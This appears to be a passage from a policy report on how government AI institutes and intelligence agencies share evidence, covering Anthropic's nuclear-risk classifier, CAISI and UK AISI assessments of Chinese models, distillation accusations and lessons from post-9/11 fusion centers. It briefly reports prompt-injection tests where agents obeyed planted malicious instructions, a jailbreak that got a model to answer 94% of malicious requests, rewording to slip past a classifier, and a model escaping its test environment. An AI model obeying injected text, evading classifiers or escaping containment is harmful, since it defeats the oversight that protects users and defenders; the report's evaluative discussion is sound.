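Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If 100 out of 10,000 conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but with a false alarm rate of 3.6% it would also flag about 356 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five would be right. The true false alarm rate could be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 3.6%.

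Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude, and it wrongly flagged some, including conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified the Middle East conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. But these prompts were deliberately worrying, and a weapons engineer trying to hide his work would be more careful. Anthropic said the classifier worked well on real conversations but gave no detection or false alarm rates for them.

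Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards. Its announcement did not include the indicators or the test prompts, so outsiders could not check whether the indicators cover the most dangerous questions, or whether rewording a question would get it past the classifier. The NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test, so a high score mainly means that the classifier's results match the NNSA's judgment. If NNSA staff had left a route to a weapon off their list, the test would probably have missed it too.

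### What secrecy costs, and what it prevents

A developer that works closely with an agency may still learn little from the agency's tests of its model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it did not publish the results of the NNSA's tests for nuclear risks, and that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance with it.

Outside scientists are worse off because they cannot repeat the test. If another company announced that its nuclear classifier had caught 97% of dangerous prompts in its own private test, nobody could tell whether it was better than Anthropic's or had been tested on easier prompts. Researchers normally settle this by running both systems on the same data.

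Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide a mistake, and people authorized to see the information can formally challenge its classification. But outsiders cannot correct errors in a test they have never seen, which is also the weakness of the NSA's classified benchmark.

Experts can check one another's work in secret. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two American nuclear weapons laboratories, have long reviewed each other's designs. They can do this because each has many scientists with the right clearance. CAISI's difficulty in hiring suggests that far fewer people have both a clearance and deep knowledge of frontier models, so a classified AI test may have one or two competent reviewers, or none.

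The case for keeping the test material secret is still strong for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Publishing successful prompts would show attackers which model to use and what to ask it, and nobody could take back the answers. The information also stays dangerous for a long time. A nuclear bomb design from the 1950s would still work, although its owner would need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is much harder to get than the design.

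The case for secrecy is weaker for findings about hacking. Software companies can repair a flaw once they know about it. After the repair, the details are much less useful to attackers but still useful to defenders, so a test result that has to stay secret at first may be safe to publish a few months later.

Developers and agencies can also publish part of a test. Anthropic could have released the number of benign prompts and a sample of the most ordinary ones, such as questions about power stations, without helping anyone build a weapon. Outsiders could then have judged how significant the result of zero false alarms was. The benign prompts that most resembled dangerous ones would be more useful to researchers, but they would also show a weapons engineer how close his questions could get to dangerous ones before the classifier flagged them.

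## What can intelligence on foreign AI developers add to civilian warning?

An institute usually cannot test a foreign model until the developer releases it. Intelligence agencies might learn about the model sooner, and might learn things the developer never publishes.

### Open and secret evidence

Once a company publishes an open-weight model, an institute can test it thoroughly on its own computers. Developers also publish technical papers, and their job advertisements offer clues about what they plan to build. Chip purchases are harder to count. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, but an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had access to at least 20,000, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Both figures may be right, since a company need not use all its chips to train one model.

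Secret collection might show what a developer or a foreign state wants to hide.

| What secret collection might show | How it could change an institute's warning |
|---|---|
| A stronger model that the developer has not released | Defenders have less time to prepare |
| A state asking a developer for hacking tools | Testers concentrate on the targets that interest that state |
| Theft of an American model's weights | The foreign state has the model already, and can remove its safeguards |
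| An accident that the developer concealed | Testers look for the same behaviour in the released model |

Suppose an institute has told water companies that attackers will be able to download a model with a certain level of hacking skill in about six months. An agency then learns that a Chinese laboratory already has such a model and will publish it next month. The companies have about five months less to prepare than they thought. The theft of model weights could also make the institute's forecast useless, because the forecast assumes that foreign developers catch up through their own work.

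### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, as President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

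The differences in security were larger. CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

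The first result matters to any business that builds an agent on DeepSeek. The second is less useful than it seems for judging what skilled attackers could do, because they can often remove an open-weight model's refusals.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, back doors or data theft in the models. He was right to distinguish security weaknesses from malicious intent, since a model that outsiders can easily hijack was not necessarily designed to spy.

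CAISI also measured how widely people used Chinese models. NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in the same period. A weakness in a little-used model endangers fewer people, although an attacker could still do harm with one copy.

By May 2026 CAISI could express the difference as a length of time. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it estimated that DeepSeek's new model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school examinations and treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance *p* that a model solves a task depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

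p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date. On its ability scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

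By DeepSeek's own figures, on benchmarks it chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public tasks whose answers V4 Pro was unlikely to have seen in training. On one of those two, which involved rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A Chinese model's average score across subjects is a poor guide to how soon attackers could use it to break into networks, because its ability can vary between subjects. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on several mathematics tests but scored 32% on hacking, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from only a subset of the tasks.

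### Britain's estimate of the open-weight gap

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that two Chinese models trailed the best closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one of the best from five months earlier. The models also made ten attempts at The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

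The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, one of UK AISI's practice networks, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new, so V4 Pro was probably more than seven months behind on that test. UK AISI gave less weight to its practice networks because it had few of them, but only eight of its 70 short tasks were at expert level.

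Other limits could make the gap look wider than it is. The institute did not tune the open models for best performance. The open models were also much cheaper to run. At list prices, one run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded.

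The closed models in UK AISI's comparison dated from February 2026 or earlier, and the institute warned that its estimate could not predict when open-weight models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. A partial answer came within weeks. On 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

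Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average against their 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on this benchmark alone, so the estimate was very uncertain.

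Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, ran its own tests and reached a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but recorded no confirmed successes on the company's hardest challenges.

The joint report came out after White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the ban was not complete. It appeared four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which gave defenders a few days' notice of a model that the American framework does not cover.

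Later estimates of the gap vary widely. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic scored 83.4. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months, partly because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips. Both figures can be right, because good models all score above 80 on that benchmark, which leaves little room for the best to stand out.

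### Who foresaw DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's R1 model caused a political and financial shock in January 2025. Outsiders do not know what the intelligence agencies had told the White House beforehand. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although some Pentagon staff had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot the previous autumn. The piece infers that the agencies had not given a clear warning, but they may have given one that officials ignored.

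There was plenty of public information about DeepSeek. Chinese media had profiled the company since 2023, and SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities. Roll Call (2021) reported that senators were pressing intelligence agencies to follow Chinese technology, and Fortune (2023) reported that officials worried the agencies invested too little in analysing public data.

Before releasing its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, OpenAI told officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to catch up.

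Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told the House science committee that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek relied on the company's analysis of its own model, which he blamed on a lack of technical expertise in government. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reported that Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" days after the shock. An institute can answer that question without secret information. CAISI took about eight months to publish its answer on R1, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took a week.

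Public threat assessments and official statements are too general to help a tester decide which model to examine first. The Director of National Intelligence's March 2025 assessment said that China wanted to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news. The Cipher Brief quotes what appears to be the 2026 edition, which repeats the 2030 goal and calls China "the most capable competitor in this field". According to a statement from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), General Joshua Rudd, nominated to lead the NSA, confirmed that China was seeking advanced chips for AI-enhanced weapons. The classified assessments may be more specific.

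### Who supplied the evidence that Chinese firms copied American models?

Developers often train new models on the answers of their own stronger models, a method called distillation. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission, usually in breach of the terms of use.

Semafor's *US raises DeepSeek security concerns* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the White House's AI adviser said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained R1 on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI made a similar claim. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, Fox News reported. By autumn 2026 it was accusing seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de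 utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the accusation official in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, where they named six companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A company's logs could hardly show what the Chinese government knew, so secret intelligence might have added something to that judgement. The agencies gave no source for it at that point in the document.

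Much of the rest could have come from the developers. Anthropic (2026) says it shares what it learns with the authorities where appropriate, so its report and the advisory may not be independent sources. Unlike Anthropic's list of seven companies, the agencies' list includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies may therefore have had other evidence, either secret or from another American company.

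Some of the advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies listed American models that they said DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns in one list.

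Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. Nobody published server logs or account records to support reports in the autumn that Moonshot and DeepSeek had copied GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). China's embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", Lawfare reported.

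Some of the best evidence is publicly available. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to produce training material and officials encouraging distillation in general, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The documents support the claim that using American models this way is common, but that does not prove that a particular company used fraudulent accounts.

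The answer matters for warning as well as trade. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If Chinese developers depended heavily on that data, the gap should widen, and defenders will have longer to prepare than the July estimate implied. An agency that knew how a Chinese laboratory had really trained its last model could help UK AISI judge this.

### The missile gap

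American intelligence has misjudged foreign technology before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That winter and again the next year, American officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles about a year after fielding its first few, and 500 a year or two later.

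Analysts had little evidence. They could follow test launches, but spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The estimates described what Soviet industry could build if it gave missiles top priority, but politicians and journalists treated them as forecasts. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, argued for high figures, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

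In September 1961, satellite photographs led US analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds similar mistakes in American discussion of Chinese AI, such as treating China's ambitions as achievements and its resources as useful capabilities. American developers also have a stake in the accusations because they want protection from copying, and supporters of tighter chip controls benefit from evidence that China is close behind, or would be without the controls. These mistakes and interests are reasons to ask for evidence, though they don't make the accusations false.

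Anyone with enough computing power can test a released model, and these tests help check claims about foreign capabilities, as satellites did for Soviet missiles in 1961. Claims about a secret model are harder to check, much like claims about those missiles in 1958. A report that a Chinese laboratory "could" train a model equal to GPT-6 Astra by spring might mean only that the laboratory has enough chips.

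### Could institute scientists check an agency's claims?

Institute scientists could check the technical part of some intelligence claims. Suppose an agency had intercepted an internal DeepSeek memo in early 2026 in which staff wrote that V4 Pro nearly equalled the best American models. The memo would have been genuine and secret, and the staff might have believed it, but it would have been misleading because CAISI's tests put the model eight months behind. Testers who had seen earlier DeepSeek models do worse on private tasks than on public ones could have warned the agency that the claim might be overstated before anyone briefed a minister.

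They could not check who was behind an account, or what the Chinese government knew. Scientists can also be wrong about foreign secrets. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, found the meat explanation plausible for years. Outsiders could prove the agencies right only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Meselson and his team were able to visit the city and interview the victims' families. In 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

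An institute that repeats an agency's claim risks its own reputation if the claim is wrong. Readers could see which models CAISI had compared in September 2025 and could challenge its measurements. That openness did not protect CAISI from the effect of Lutnick's remark about "adversary AI", which encouraged critics to read the whole report as politics. The May 2026 report did more for CAISI's reputation because it found that V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result unfavorable to American companies.

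CAISI did not sign the September 2026 advisory on distillation, and so did not endorse a judgement about the Chinese government that it could not have tested. But it had tested GPT-5 within two months of that model's release, and its staff would have been well placed to notice that R1 was older than GPT-5.

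## What do the post-9/11 reforms and US fusion centers show?

The largest attempt to combine information from intelligence agencies and civilian bodies began in the United States after the al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001. Auditors, senators and campaigners have examined the reforms many times in the more than 20 years since. The reforms provide the longest public record of what happens after a government tells its agencies to share information.

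### What the 9/11 Commission found

In January 2000 the CIA tracked two al-Qaeda members, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, to a meeting in Malaysia. Its officers knew that Mihdhar had an American visa, and two months later they learned that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put either man on the government's watchlist until August 2001. Meanwhile they lived in San Diego, where Hazmi's name was in the telephone directory. On 11 September they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

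*How to Do It?*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report that proposed remedies, says the NSA also had information that would have helped identify Hazmi in January 2000. The information was available only on request, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, an agency sent information through a channel that few people had access to, or an official asked for information but the rules prohibited sharing it.

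The 9/11 Commission blamed the need-to-know rule, which assumes that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Officials also had an incentive to withhold information, because they risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much but faced no penalty for sharing too little.

It proposed that authors separate the facts in a report from how an agency had obtained them, and first write the version that the most people could read. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the system would record who had looked at what. In effect, an agency would write the tearline first, without waiting for another body to request one.

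The Commission also thought "information sharing" was too narrow a description of the problem. In each of its examples, the case had no manager with the power to draw on any agency's intelligence, assign the work and follow it up.

### What the reformers built

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence, established the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) and required what became the Information Sharing Environment. States and cities were already setting up fusion centers, offices where local police, federal officers and others exchange reports of possible threats. Britain had opened its Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) in 2003.

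| Body | Began | Who runs it | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCTC | 2004 | The Director of National Intelligence | Combines intelligence on international terrorism and plans work for other agencies |
| Information Sharing Environment | 2004 | A program manager | Common rules and standards for sharing |
| Fusion centers | Mostly after 2001 | States and cities, with federal money and staff | Pass threat reports between local and federal bodies |
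| JTAC | 2003 | MI5 | Assesses terrorist threats and sets the UK threat level |

NCTC faced a severe test on Christmas Day 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit with nearly 300 people on board, but his explosives failed. His father had warned American officials in Nigeria about him the month before, and the intelligence agencies had separate reports that al-Qaeda in Yemen planned to use a Nigerian in an attack. A White House review concluded that analysts had access to this information but that nobody had put it together. The reforms had largely solved the problem of access in this case, but nobody had clear responsibility for pursuing the lead.

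Agencies responded by adding more names to their databases. By the end of 2013, NCTC's central database of known and suspected terrorists listed about 1.1 million people. A longer list is less likely to miss an attacker, but an analyst learns less from finding a name on it.

JTAC has a simpler design, in which about 16 departments and agencies send staff to work together at MI5's headquarters. They assess threats but leave investigations to MI5 and the police. A GCHQ analyst can ask a police analyst a question in person, without writing a formal request.

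JTAC still made a serious misjudgement in May 2005, when it lowered the threat level after concluding that no group had both the intent and the ability to attack Britain at the time. Six weeks later, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. MI5 had come across two of them during an earlier investigation but had not treated them as a priority. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that lowering the threat level had affected the chances of preventing the attack. A joint centre can combine what its members know, but it can still misjudge a threat if they have not followed up the relevant lead.

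### The Senate investigation of fusion centers

Outsiders have examined fusion centers more closely than any other part of the system. On 3 October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of an inquiry led by Tom Coburn, a Republican. Carl Levin, a Democrat, also signed the report.

Federal officers stationed at fusion centers sent draft reports to the Department of Homeland Security in Washington, where reviewers decided whether to share them with other agencies. The investigators read all 610 drafts from April 2009 through April 2010. Reviewers had cancelled 188, or 31%, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

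The published reports were not much better. Only 94 of the 386 unclassified ones had any connection with terrorism, and most of the others concerned ordinary crime, such as smuggling drugs or cash. More than a quarter of the 94 seemed to duplicate reports that the FBI was already circulating faster, and some repeated old news stories or press releases. Such duplication can lead to circular reporting, in which one source is mistaken for several.

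Department officials described terrorism cases in which they said the centers had played an important part. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the investigators found that these accounts did not always match the facts and that no center had made a "clear and unique" contribution to stopping a plot or catching a terrorist.

No one could establish what the centers had cost either. Estimates of federal spending since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The money went to states as general security grants, and officials kept poor records of where it ended up. San Diego's center bought 55 flat-screen televisions, which staff said they used partly to watch the news.

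### Were the senators fair?

The department called the findings out of date. A spokesman said that investigators had relied on limited data from two to three years earlier, that the department had already fixed many of the problems, and that the committee had refused to look at relevant intelligence, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012). The sample did end almost two and a half years before publication. Coburn accused the department of deliberately obstructing the inquiry, according to The Washington Times.

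Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee, made the more substantial objection that the investigators had not reviewed the finished assessments that analysts in Washington wrote using raw reports from the centers. He credited the centers with hundreds of tips that had led to FBI investigations. Police organisations added that the centers dealt with all kinds of crime, so counting terrorism cases missed much of their value to local forces.

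Looking for a "unique" contribution, as the senators did, is also a harsh test for a body whose purpose is to combine information. If a center matches a police record with an FBI lead, both facts came from someone else, and the FBI might have found the record anyway. In the worked example of the water company, only the two findings together justified a warning, but the people who compared them would get no credit under a test that counts only original information.

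These objections weaken the finding about plots but do little to defend the reports themselves. A draft that the department's own reviewers rejected was no use to an analyst in Washington. Supporters also tended to measure the centers by their activity. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run a Justice Department program on suspicious activity reports, told Government Executive that the centers had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports in the preceding year, but he did not say how many had proved useful.

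Later reviews found better procedures but little evidence of results. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2014) reported that the 78 centers scored an average of 92 out of 100 in the 2013 assessment. The scores measured whether centers had suitable policies and procedures, not whether they improved security. *Value of Terrorism Prevention Centers Remains Unproven*, a Senate Homeland Security Committee press release, described the scores as self-awarded and said the department had not tried to measure 10 of the 11 indicators it had devised for the centers' effect on security.

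Federal funding was still hard to trace. GAO reported that officials first identified $124 million in federal grants for the centers in 2012, then found that states had wrongly counted about $60 million in projects as fusion center work. The department agreed to check future figures more carefully.

In 2025 GAO reviewed the department's intelligence office, which leads federal support for the centers. It found that the office had not consistently carried out its duties, dating from 2013, to oversee the rest of the department's intelligence work, including by proposing a joint budget and reviewing programmes. GAO also reported that, as of May 2025, the office had still not completed a 2017 recommendation to set formal rules for how its field staff work with other parts of the department. These findings make the department's assurances harder to rely on, though they do not measure the centers'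 performance.

### Reports on lawful activity

Some of the cancelled drafts described people doing nothing illegal. One was about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others covered American citizens who had spoken at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. Another described a motorcycle club's leaflet advising members to be polite if the police stopped them. Department reviewers cancelled 40 drafts after raising concerns about privacy or civil liberties.

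The review caught many bad reports before other agencies saw them, but it delayed the good ones by months. The department also kept cancelled drafts for a year or more, though its own rules probably required it to delete them. It had given the officers who wrote the drafts as little as a week's training before sending them to the centers.

The federal review did not cover what the centers sent to local police. In 2009 Missouri's fusion center told officers that members of armed militias usually supported certain political candidates, including the congressman Ron Paul. The state withdrew the document after protests. An officer who had read it might have treated a campaign bumper sticker as a sign of danger.

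NCTC's powers over personal data also grew. Before March 2012, it generally had to delete information about Americans with no known link to terrorism within 180 days. New rules then let it keep whole databases from other agencies for up to five years while analysts searched them for such links.

Critics describe similar growth at the fusion centers. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, says participants routinely give immigration officers sensitive police data in breach of state and local protections. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute that has long criticised the centers, wants regular audits and a special inspector general for the whole network. In *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, written for the Brennan Center in October, Patel (2026) argued that a presidential order had turned post-9/11 cooperation between federal and local police against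 the administration's political opponents.

By then others were complaining that the system had become too weak. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said the Trump administration had removed more than 1,300 Homeland Security staff from work on preventing and responding to terrorism and had delayed or cancelled nearly $1 billion in grants (EIN Presswire, *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure*). Police1's *Rebuilding intelligence and information sharing in a changing threat landscape* warned that many of the systems had weakened because of limited resources and changing priorities. President Trump has justified his changes as a way to remove corrupt officials from the intelligence agencies (WXXI News, *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, 2026).

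Patel and Peters may both be right, because a government can cut the number of people who check intelligence and keep using the powers, databases and contacts that earlier governments created.

### The leaks of 2010

While fusion centers were sending Washington too many poor reports, another part of the government was sharing good ones too widely. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a young US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and nearly half a million military reports from classified systems and gave them to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. The files included reports on civilian deaths that the public had not seen and the names of people who had helped American forces.

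Manning, an analyst, was cleared to read the State Department cables, but her job did not require most of them. After 2001 the department had made them available on a military network with hundreds of thousands of users, so that soldiers and analysts abroad could read what diplomats reported. Nobody noticed at the time that she was copying cables from embassies all over the world, though investigators later traced many of her downloads through computer records.

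The 9/11 Commission had recommended a network that controlled who could read each piece of information and left an audit trail. The builders of the cable system allowed wide access without enough of these controls. The State Department reacted by cutting the military network off from its cable database, so soldiers with a good reason to read the cables lost access too.

In 2011 President Obama ordered new programmes to detect staff who might leak secrets, and agencies then tightened their rules. These measures did not prevent Edward Snowden, a contractor who managed NSA computer systems, from copying a large collection of the agency's files and giving it to journalists in 2013.

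Fusion centers also had a leak in 2020, when hackers broke into a contractor that served them and exposed hundreds of thousands of sensitive records from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other law enforcement agencies, according to the Brennan Center. The hackers could get the FBI's records without breaking into the FBI because the records were on a less secure company's computers. Each organization that joins a sharing arrangement adds another place where someone can steal the information.

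### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Police can produce huge numbers of terrorism reports, usually about people, while AI institutes produce only a few test results, which are about models. Federal officers at fusion centers drafted about 47 reports a month in the period the senators studied, while CAISI completed about two evaluations a month between August 2024 and May 2026. At that volume, specialists can check each result before it is shared, so an institute does not need a system that collects every vague suspicion for someone in Washington to sort.

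The difference in numbers also makes a mistake more serious. One bad report among 610 does limited harm, but ministers might change policy because of a single evaluation. The closest precedent is a false alarm from November 2011, when the Illinois fusion center reported that someone in Russia had hacked a water company's control system and damaged a pump. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office sent the claim to Congress and the intelligence agencies.

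The FBI and DHS cyber specialists found no attack on the water pump. A contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in months earlier at the company's request, and the pump had failed for another reason. His user name was in the records next to the Russian address, so a telephone call could have settled the matter. DHS officials later defended the report as a success because it had generated interest, and said that the intelligence office did not make analytical judgements about the information it passed on, according to the ACLU's *DHS Issued False ‘Water Pump Hack’ Report; Called It a ‘Success’*, a summary of a *Wired* article.

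An official could make the same mistake with an AI developer's logs. Thousands of requests from one foreign address might come from a hacking group, a university or a company that sells access to many customers. Someone at the developer is most likely to know which. An institute's specialists can ask the developer the right questions, and should do so before an intelligence agency circulates the claim, because recipients tend to remember the alarm better than the correction.

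Test results also differ from terrorism reports in who needs them. The Commission objected to the need-to-know rule because nobody could predict which police officer or analyst would recognise a suspect. With a dangerous model, officials can usually tell in advance who needs the details. The developer has to fix the model, and a few specialists at the NCSC or CISA need enough information to advise companies. Sharing the details with hundreds of thousands of people would add little except more chances of a leak. A collection of prompts that defeat several developers' safeguards would be especially valuable to a thief and to the developers' rivals.

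The Commission's objection applies much better to information going from agencies to testers. An agency that learns how hostile groups use AI cannot easily predict which testers could use it. In the invented case of the retrained power station model, the NSA had no reason to think of a Canadian institute whose 40 tasks all involved office networks. A shareable version written at the start would have shown the testers that there was something to ask about.

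The comparison also becomes closer when institutes handle reports of misuse. Each account report concerns a person who may be innocent, and there could be a great many reports. Anthropic's first accusation against three Chinese companies involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If developers started sending such material to CAISI routinely, its staff would face questions that many fusion center officers could not answer, such as which names to include, how long to keep them and when an unusual request is simply a lawful one.

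Someone has to take charge whatever the kind of threat. In the Medicare case, the ASD and Australia's AI institute could have known everything on the same day and still each left it to the other to examine the agent's behaviour. Analysts missed the Christmas Day plot even though they had the relevant reports. If a developer sends an incident report to both CAISI and the NSA, one of them has to decide who will call the developer, who will warn possible victims and when the matter is closed.

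The Commission warned that putting one body in charge could concentrate too much power. It wanted a law or presidential order to define what its proposed center could tell other agencies to do. Executive Order 14409 assigns the NSA Director a decision about dangerous models but does not name an official who must follow up on a report from another agency.

The Commission also favored joint work because terrorism analysts and linguists were scarce and at least five separate units were competing for them. The United States now has a similar shortage of people with both a high clearance and expert knowledge of frontier models. If CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department each build a full team, all three may be too weak to check a difficult result.

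The fusion centers' trouble in proving their worth began long before the Senate investigated them. Officials recorded how many reports they had written but not what happened next, and by 2014 it was too late to reconstruct most of that information. CAISI's published total of more than 40 evaluations is also a count of work done, with no measure of its effects. A more useful record would give the date of each warning, who received it, what they changed in response and whether they already knew about the problem. An institute could keep that record secret where necessary and let a cleared auditor read it.

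## Do intelligence links make AI developers less candid with government institutes?

An institute would have few warnings to record if developers stopped telling it about their problems. Candour here means volunteering more than a developer must disclose. A developer that gives CAISI a model under an agreement is cooperating, but it is candid if it also mentions that an earlier version broke out of its test environment, or that its own staff doubt the safeguards. Testers need this information because they may have only a few weeks with a model that the developer's staff have studied for months.

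The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. No general US federal law does, so making the same report to the US government can be a sign of candour.

No published study appears to have tested whether links with intelligence agencies change what developers volunteer to government institutes. To test this, a researcher would need to know what each developer had withheld. The available evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns access to models, which is easier to measure than candour.

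### Why developers might say less

Every agency that receives a developer's secrets adds people and computers that could leak them. Some secrets are also useful to intelligence agencies. For example, a developer whose model has found a flaw in widely used software may hesitate to tell an institute if the NSA or GCHQ could exploit the flaw instead of getting it fixed.

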